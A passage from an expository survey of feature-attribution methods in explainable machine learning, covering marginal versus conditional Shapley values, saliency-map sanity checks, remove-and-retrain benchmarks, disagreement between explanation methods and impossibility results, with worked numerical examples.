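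Covert and colleagues reject the third premise because they treat a model's output as an estimate of the probability of an answer given all the features. If only some features are known, the output should then estimate the probability given those features. They prove that only conditional removal keeps all these estimates consistent with one another and with the distribution of the data. Marginal removal does this only if the features are independent.

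The proof doesn't refute Janzing and colleagues, because they treat the model as a mechanism, and a mechanism's output need not be a good estimate of anything when someone sets one input by hand. Covert and colleagues accept that other ways of removing features may be better for users who want to know how a model calculates its predictions.

They also cite psychology in support of conditional removal. When people imagine how an accident could have been avoided, they tend to replace something surprising with something more likely. Conditional removal similarly gives more weight to likely alternatives. But explanations may be easier to understand without it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found explanations clearest when the method drew every missing feature independently, which produces the most unrealistic inputs.

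### A feature and its copy

An example adapted from Janzing and colleagues illustrates the difference. Let a model's output be f = x1, where x1 is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let x2 always equal x1. The model does not use x2. At (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.

| Known features | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
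| x2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two kinds of removal differ only when x2 alone is known. With marginal removal, x1 could still take either value, so the average output is 0. With conditional removal, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so the output is 1.

With marginal removal, the Shapley values are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. With conditional removal, whichever feature becomes known first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2.

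Each pair of numbers is right for a different situation. Someone who can change x2 by hand will find that it has no effect on the output, and in that situation an "unknown" input is one that is disconnected from the program. An observer who can't see x1 but learns that x2 is 1 can predict the output perfectly, and here "unknown" means that the observer hasn't seen the input.

### The cost of each choice

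Marginal removal has to run the model on inputs that never occur, such as (1, −1). This does no harm when f is exactly x1, but a trained model could equally well be

g = x1 + c(x1 − x2)

for any number c. The term in brackets is zero whenever x2 is a copy of x1, so g gives the same output as f in every real case. Its marginal Shapley values at (1, 1) are 1 + c and −c. With c = 10, these are 11 and −10. With c = −1, g is simply x2, and all the credit moves to x2. Conditional removal gives 1/2 and 1/2 for every c.

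Marginal contributions can depend on c, which no training data could determine. A dishonest designer could also choose c to move credit away from a feature that the model should not be using. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to unrealistic inputs and deliberate manipulation among the known weaknesses of SHAP. A defender of marginal removal can answer that f and g are different functions. If a faulty sensor reported (1, −1), f would output 1, while g with c = 10 would output 21.

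The drawback of conditional removal is that it credits features the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index, which the model didn't use, to the features to explain, conditional removal gave it credit and reduced the other features' shares. In the copy example, nine unused copies would reduce the share of x1, the only feature the model uses, to 1/10.

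A lender may leave a sensitive feature out of a model that still depends on it through correlated features. Chen and colleagues note that conditional removal can reveal this dependence, but they point out that a simple check of correlations can also find such features. Conditional removal also can't show how the dependence arises. At (1, 1), for example, x2 gets 1/2 whether the model uses x1, x2 or both.

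*True to the Model or True to the Data?* recommends marginal removal for explanations that are true to the model and conditional removal for explanations that are true to the data. Its credit-risk example uses logistic regression to predict loan defaults from LendingClub data. The test ranks each applicant's features by Shapley value and sets up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was almost certain, because a marginal Shapley value in a linear model is the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change that the test produces. The test also doesn't account for the way real applicants who change one feature often change others with it.

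The biological example used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional removal assigned some credit to the dropped genes, so its ranking found more of the 40. Marginal removal worked about as well with a different model that spread its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to train, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. This favours changing the model over changing the explanation when the aim is to learn about the data.

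Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is best for most explanations. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this approach separates the model from the setting where people use it, which makes it harder to judge the model's effects on real populations. The objection is strong for questions about discrimination, where correlations between features are part of the harm, but weaker for an engineer who wants to find out which inputs a program reads.

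Practice is still divided between conditional and marginal removal. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional Shapley values as standard, but notes that analysts usually have to approximate the conditional distribution. Marginal removal was the default in the SHAP software that Covert and colleagues describe.

*RelShap* (2026) examines cases in which one feature is calculated from another, such as an age group from an age. If the model is αx1 + βx2 and x2 is calculated from x1, knowing x1 determines x2, but not the reverse. Half of the contribution that marginal removal would give x2 then moves to x1. For the model f = x1, this rule assigns the whole contribution to x1 if x2 was calculated from x1, but splits it equally between them if x1 was calculated from x2. The rule avoids some impossible inputs, but it makes the explanation depend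 on how someone built the dataset as well as on the model.

### Why a Bayesian network mostly avoids the dispute

A Bayesian network defines a joint distribution over all its variables, so it can represent an unknown finding without an outside distribution. Conditional removal is therefore true to the model. It is also true to the data to the extent that the network describes the data accurately.

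Marginal removal may not be possible. In the example of the car that won't start, a flat battery or an empty tank always prevents the car from starting. To remove the failure to start while keeping the empty tank, marginal removal requires the probability of a flat battery given that the car starts with an empty tank. The network gives a car with an empty tank zero probability of starting, so this conditional probability is zero divided by zero.

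The network can also represent the difference between a feature and the value that reaches the program, a distinction central to Janzing and colleagues' argument. If a fuel gauge sometimes sticks, the modeller can include the gauge and the tank as separate variables, then use the model to work out what would happen if the gauge gave a false reading. The dispute arises again only if someone uses the network to produce a table of predictions, discards the probabilities of the findings, and tries to explain the table alone.

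### A conflict that adds up to zero

Even when features are removed conditionally, the analyst must still choose how to summarize their effects. In the car example, entering each finding alone assigns a contribution only to the failure to start, while removing each one assigns a contribution only to the empty tank. With two features, the Shapley value is always the average of these two results, here +0.213 for the failure to start and −0.213 for the empty tank.

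The two contributions sum to zero, which matches the unchanged probability. Their opposite signs show that the two pieces of evidence cancelled out and were not irrelevant. Each of the simpler tests shows only one side of this conflict. But the size of each contribution is easy to misread. The empty tank's contribution is −0.213, yet if the mechanic no longer knew that the tank was empty, the probability would rise by 0.426, twice that amount.

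*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) treats negative contributions like this one as a fault. In its example, a blood glucose reading depends on diabetes and on how much carbohydrate the patient ate at breakfast. Diabetes has a prior probability of 15%. Suppose the reading is 135 and the carbohydrate intake is 110, against an average of 60. By the paper's formula, the reading alone raises the probability of diabetes to 37%. Adding the carbohydrate intake lowers it to below 0.1%, because a breakfast that large fully explains the reading. The Shapley values are about +0.04 for the reading and −0.18 for breakfast.

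A reader could wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. To prevent this, Martin and Haufe treat the other features as set by intervention instead of observed when they measure a feature's effect. If someone forces the glucose reading to a value, the reading gives no information about its causes, so breakfast gets a contribution of zero.

This answers a question about the causes of diabetes, but it leaves out breakfast, which is why the model does not assign a high probability to diabetes after the reading. In the car example, the same calculation gives +0.213 to the failure to start and 0 to the empty tank, even though the empty tank is the only reason not to suspect the battery. The contributions therefore no longer add up to the actual change, which is zero. Asymmetric Shapley values, which count only the orders in which causes come before their effects, give zero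 to both findings. Their sum is correct, but they don't show that the two findings affect the prediction in opposite directions.

### Which features act together, and by what route

However the analyst removes features and summarizes their effects, one number per feature can't record the effect of every subset of features on the output. Even with two features, very different models can share the same Shapley values. In each model below, each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the input is (1, 1), and the average output is 0. In the first, x2 is a copy of x1 and removal is conditional. In the other two, the features are independent.

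| Model | Either feature entered alone | Either feature removed alone | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = x1, with x2 a copy | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| f = (x1 + x2)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| f = x1·x2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Either feature is enough in the first model, each contributes half the effect in the second, and neither has any effect without the other in the third. Reporting both simple tests beside the Shapley value would separate these cases, but would take about 2n extra predictions. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) similarly divides a feature's importance across a whole dataset into what the feature contributes alone, what comes from interactions and what comes from dependence between features. *MinShap* (2026) also deals with whole datasets, and shows that a feature can have positive Shapley importance even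 if it adds nothing once all the others are known.

The extra columns still can't show which features are partners. Compare these two models of four independent features, each +1 or −1:

first model: (x1·x2 + x3·x4)/2

second model: (x1·x3 + x2·x4)/2

When all four features are 1, both models output 1. In both, every feature scores 0 when entered alone and 1/2 when removed alone, and has a Shapley value of 1/4. But if x1 and x2 both change to −1, the first model still outputs 1 and the second outputs −1. Predicting the effect of changing two features therefore requires knowing how the model pairs the features. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) scores pairs and larger groups for this reason, as SPEX does for language models.

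Günther and colleagues propose a more modest remedy for non-experts who receive an explanation. The provider would add a card stating how stable the SHAP values are, whether strong interactions break their connection with the prediction, and which conclusions the reader may draw. This puts the responsibility on the organisation that has access to the model. It would also reveal when the numbers support no useful conclusion, which some providers may prefer not to publish.

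A feature's contribution also doesn't show the route by which the feature affects the prediction. Age might enter a model of heart disease directly and also raise blood pressure, which is another input. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) discusses Shapley values for paths in a causal graph, which would give separate numbers to the direct effect of age and its effect through blood pressure. These paths are causal relationships in the world, so the analyst has to know the causal graph to trace them. They differ from the paths through a trained network's hidden units, which no method that only removes inputs and records outputs can trace.

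## Testing whether contributions match what the model does

Researchers rarely know the correct contributions for a trained network, so they test explanation methods indirectly. They can change the network and see whether the explanation changes, or delete the features with the largest contributions and see whether the prediction changes. Researchers have disputed what a good result on either kind of test proves.

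### Scrambling the network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an explanation of a network's predictions should at least change when random weights replace the learned ones. They tested this on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, by randomizing its weights layer by layer from the output down until no learned weights remained. At each stage, they compared the new heatmap, which shows every pixel's contribution, with the original.

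Randomizing the network's weights changed the heatmaps of plain derivatives and of GradCAM, which draws a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which computes derivatives but discards the negative ones at each rectifier unit, gave almost the same heatmap even when every weight was random. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model.

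Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute contribution stayed similar. But when the ranking took signs into account, its correlation with the original fell to about zero almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a correlation near zero after scrambling only the last layer.

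The outline remains because integrated gradients multiplies an average derivative by the pixel's difference from the baseline. In a linear model with a black baseline, each contribution is the pixel's value times its weight. Suppose four pixels have values 0, 0, 5 and 5. Weights of 1, 2, −1 and 2 give contributions of 0, 0, −5 and 10, while new weights of −2, 1, 1 and −3 give 0, 0, 5 and −15. In both heatmaps, the black pixels are blank and the fourth pixel is the strongest, so anyone who looks only at brightness will miss that every nonzero contribution has changed sign.

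Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorising the examples. For a handwritten digit, guided backpropagation still gave positive contributions to most of the strokes, and integrated gradients still showed the digit's shape. An analyst could easily have mistaken either heatmap for one from a network trained on the correct labels.

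Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed the similarity between heatmaps for trained and untrained networks to the choice of test images. A typical test photograph has one object in the centre, and even an untrained network may respond mainly to that object, so the correct heatmaps for the two networks would look alike. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct heatmaps should differ. In one, each image consisted of two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from a chosen group of classes determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the network trained on this task, but highlighted both photographs for two networks without that training.

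Designing the task this way provides a known answer, as ContextCite's test with hidden instructions did for language models. But the answer is only as reliable as the network, which was right about 77% of the time. When it was wrong, a faithful heatmap might well have highlighted the baboon.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) objected that the test rewards heatmaps for changing when the network is randomized. A method that ignored the network and output new random numbers each time would therefore score extremely well. Derivatives in deep networks are noisy, which may be partly why they passed the test.

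Scrambling the top layers also leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful heatmap should leave it blank both before and after scrambling. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised the weights of single layers in one such network, ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. When they covered parts of images instead, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than derivatives or integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking from scrambling.

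These objections don't account for every failure. Guided backpropagation's heatmaps stayed the same even when all the layers were random, so surviving lower layers cannot be the reason. Yona and Greenfeld's argument can explain this result, but it implies that on ordinary photographs these heatmaps may not distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, which is a serious limitation for someone looking for faults in what a network has learned. An unchanged heatmap is therefore a useful warning, but a change is very weak evidence that the heatmap reflects what the network learned, because random noise would also change.

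### Deleting pixels and retraining

A weakness of deletion tests, like the ones that compared AttnLRP with other methods, is that the model may fail either because it lost important information or because the input is strange. A photograph full of grey patches, for example, looks unlike anything in the model's training data.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so the damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed for the task, which the original network could not use.

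They therefore proposed deleting the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then training a new network from scratch. If its accuracy falls sharply, the deleted pixels must have held information that the remaining ones don't. They tested this on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, using the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until the 12 useless features were gone.

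Hooker and colleagues found that derivatives, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking of the pixels on three collections of photographs, however many pixels were deleted. SmoothGrad, which averages derivatives over noisy copies of the image, did no better than random either. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the derivatives before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) similarly reported that, on small photographs, deleting up to 70% of the pixels in the order given by integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks) did not reduce the retrained network's accuracy.

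These results are less damaging than they seem, because a retrained network can replace a deleted feature with a duplicate that the original network ignored. Photographs contain many such duplicates. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy is gone, so they recommend testing at several levels of deletion.

Retraining can also reward an explanation that contains no information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with an example where the correct label always equals x1 and x2 is unrelated to it. If half of a group of models rely on x1 and the other half mistakenly rely on x2, faithful explanations rank x2 first for the second half, and deleting x2 leaves the label easy to learn. A rule that always ranks x1 first gets a perfect score without using any information about the models. The 2008 test on five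 artificial problems had the same weakness.

With real images, the test favours blurry heatmaps. Song and colleagues compared deleting random single pixels with deleting one random rectangle of the same total area in photographs of 200 bird species. Neither choice depends on the model, but accuracy after retraining was very different between the two.

| Share of the image deleted | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
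|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the contents of a large hole. Blurring a heatmap joins scattered pixels into patches, so it should improve the score even though it cannot add information about the model. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. ROAD, a newer version of the test meant to reduce such problems, had the same bias, with improvements in 78 of 81. Blurring clearly tends to improve the scores, although the comparisons are not independent because they share datasets and networks.

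This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels. It doesn't explain why derivatives did worse than random pixels, which are about as scattered as possible. Derivatives may have done worse because the deleted pixels trace the object's outline, so a new network could learn to recognise a bird from the shape of the holes.

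Without retraining, the test runs the original model on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Retraining avoids this problem but tests a different model, so it is better suited to finding which parts of an image are informative than to finding which parts a particular network uses.

### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. Of the 25 interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 22 almost always did so, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. They considered two explanations to disagree if the top features, their order or their signs differed, but they didn't expect the numbers themselves to match.

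Krishna and colleagues used these complaints to define six measures of agreement between explanations. Suppose one explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend lists prior offences (+), age (−) and time in jail (+) as its top three features, in that order. Another lists prior offences (+), time in jail (+) and sex (−). Two of the three features are in both lists, so *feature agreement* is 2/3. Only prior offences has the same position in both, so *rank agreement* is 1/3. The two shared features have matching signs, so *sign agreement* is 2/3. A stricter measure requires the same position and sign, and is 1/3 here. The last two measures compare how the explanations order a set of features chosen by the user. One uses rank correlation, and the other counts the pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

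Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, derivatives, derivatives times inputs, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. On COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about reoffending, some pairs of methods consistently agreed and others consistently disagreed. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders on several cases. Feature agreement was higher, but this means little because they measured it on the top five of the seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and random lists share 71% on average.

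Disagreement was worse for news articles, where each word is a feature. Among the top 11 words, most pairs of methods had the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on large image patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels.

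Some of this disagreement is harmless, since derivatives and integrated gradients measure different things. Methods can also agree and still be inaccurate. For example, LIME and Kernel SHAP both switch patches off, so if the network handles missing patches badly, the results of both will reflect that.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, and lets the developer adjust how much. This changes the model but doesn't show which explanation of the original was right. It could still be a reasonable tradeoff if the new model really is simpler.

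Even a single method can give conflicting explanations for two equally good models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a proof checked by the program Lean, that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models, and order every pair of features. In the earlier example of a feature and its copy, the models f = x1 and f = x2 give the same output in every real case, but a faithful ranking puts x1 first for one model and x2 first for the other. An analyst can make the rankings agree by declaring a tie, but then they no longer order the two features.

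### Why a total doesn't predict the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for flexible models, using a feature's contribution to infer whether increasing the feature would raise the prediction can be no better than guessing. People often make this inference. For example, if income contributed +0.2 to a loan applicant's score, they may conclude that a higher income would raise the score further. The result covers SHAP, integrated gradients and any other method that meets two conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction minus the average output over some baseline, and if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature must get the contribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

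Three models that use only the applicant's income show why. Income has five equally common levels, and the applicant is at level 3.

| Income level | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 (the applicant) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| Contribution of income | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.12 |

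With only one feature, the first property means that the contribution must equal the prediction minus the average. Moving up a level helps the applicant in model A and hurts them in model B, yet the contribution is +0.2 in both. Models A and C behave identically around level 3, but their contributions have opposite signs because the models differ at levels 1 and 5.

The general proof has the same structure:

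1. Choose any behaviour of the model near the applicant, such as rising or falling with income.
2. Adjust the model's output far from the applicant until the average takes whatever value is needed. The contribution can then be any number at all.
3. Do this for a rising model and a falling one, so that both have the same contribution.
4. Any rule that uses only the contribution must now treat the two models alike. If it answers "rising" with probability p, it is right about the first with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p.

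The two probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who guessed by flipping a coin without looking at the model. Adding more features doesn't help, because the second property allows the same construction for one feature of a larger model. Bilodeau and colleagues assume only that the class of models includes functions made of a few straight pieces, which is true of neural networks with rectifier units. These methods do work correctly for linear models, which don't include such functions.

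The theorem concerns the worst case, so it may still be possible to do better than guessing with the models that people actually train. For instance, the output of a lender's model might always rise with income, though someone who knows that can predict the effect of a raise without a contribution. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for very simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where a comes from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the contribution and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. For example, let n = 2 and let x average 0 and x² average 3/4 over the baseline. The contribution is then a/4 − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs differ when a is between 1/2 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

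The researchers then tested trained neural networks on eight tabular and image datasets. They varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and asked whether a higher value raised the output and whether the feature had a noticeable effect. On both questions, the accuracy of SHAP and integrated gradients was close to that of random guessing. Derivatives, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images, where the features were single pixels.

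These results don't show that the contributions are wrong. In model B, a contribution of +0.2 correctly shows that the applicant scored 0.2 above average. Researchers make a mistake when they use it to answer a different question. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues quote a clinical trials study in which the researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

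Their remedy is to run the model on the changed inputs. Three predictions show what happens to the applicant at levels 2, 3 and 4. This takes a lot of computation when many features could change together, but it answers the applicant's question. For a small enough change, the derivative is also reliable.

### An irrelevant feature with the largest score

Other critics compare Shapley values with logic-based explanations. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines an explanation as a smallest sufficient set of feature values, meaning that they guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are, and that dropping any of them removes the guarantee. A feature is relevant if its value is in at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. Changing an irrelevant feature alone never changes the prediction, and no smallest set of changes that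 would change it includes an irrelevant feature.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) includes a function of four yes-or-no features that we can picture as a vault. The vault opens if the power is on (x4 = 1) and exactly two of its three keys (x1, x2 and x3) are turned. Suppose the power is on and all three keys are turned, so the vault stays shut. The three turned keys guarantee this whether or not the power is on, and any set of features that guarantees it must include all three. The keys are therefore relevant and the power is irrelevant.

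To find the power's Shapley value, we need its effect when different numbers of keys are known to be turned. All 16 combinations are equally common.

| Keys known to be turned | Chance of opening, power unknown | Chance of opening, power known to be on | Effect of the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | +3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, the power is equally likely to come after zero, one, two or three keys, so its Shapley value is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about +0.17. The four values must add up to 0 − 3/16, which leaves −23/192, or about −0.12, for each key. The power supply is irrelevant but has the largest score, so someone who ranks the features by size would examine it first.

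Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) make the same criticism in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, using a small decision tree. They later proved that functions with such faults exist for any number of features above two or three, so the problem isn't limited to tiny examples. The proofs don't establish how often it occurs in trained models.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that the power's score is accurate but measures something else. The score is positive because having the power on makes the vault more likely to open until we know about all the keys, but the keys outweighed it. On this reading, the contributions show which facts made opening more or less likely, not which facts were needed to keep the vault shut.

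The sign doesn't always prevent confusion, however. For example, x1 AND (x2 OR x3) is 0 at (0, 0, 1) because x1 is 0. Here x2 is irrelevant, since x3 already makes the bracket true, but it still gets a contribution of −1/24. This is in the same direction as the prediction, so a reader would naturally take x2 to be a small part of the reason for the answer.

Another option is to redefine the game. Huang and Marques-Silva mention proposals to combine Shapley values with sufficient sets. A simple version gives a set of features a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, then calculates Shapley values as usual. For the vault, each key gets 1/3 and the power gets 0. An irrelevant feature always gets 0 in this game, because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient.

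The new game ignores how likely each value is, which the old one was meant to take into account. Suppose an alarm sounds when x1 and x2 are both on, and that x1 is on 99% of the time and x2 is independently on 1% of the time. When the alarm sounds, the ordinary Shapley values are 0.005 for x1 and 0.985 for x2, because x2 is rarely on. The new game gives each 1/2. Equal values are right for explaining what the alarm needed, but an engineer asking why it went off today would prefer the ordinary Shapley values.

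Measures with guarantees are also hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva propose a measure built from a list of all the smallest sufficient sets, which they say will be difficult to produce for complex models. They argue that any Shapley-style measure that respects relevance is unlikely to be fast to compute, even for a class of logical circuits where ordinary Shapley values can be computed quickly.

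They originally set out to check the SHAP software against exact Shapley values on such circuits. The numbers essentially never matched, and the two methods almost never ranked the features in the same order. They calculated the exact values as if all inputs were equally common, while SHAP averages over the reference cases it is given, so some of the mismatch could come from that difference rather than from errors in the software.

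### Whether people can use the numbers

A faithful contribution can still mislead the person who reads it. The best experimental evidence so far for showing people explanations comes from the INSITE study and the study with 122 students. Neither included a group that saw plausible but false contributions, so neither shows whether the content of the explanations mattered or only their presence.

There is some evidence that explanations can make people worse at finding errors. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people less able to detect and correct a model's mistakes. They also cite research in which data scientists misunderstood the explanation tools they were using. Developers can even build a model that makes objectionable decisions but produces explanations that look harmless.

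To study what people do when explanations conflict, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which one they would rely on. In 68% of responses, participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed, but the team had picked the pairs to show various levels of agreement, so this figure is weak evidence of how common disagreement is. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide, and hardly any chose a method because it answered the question at hand.
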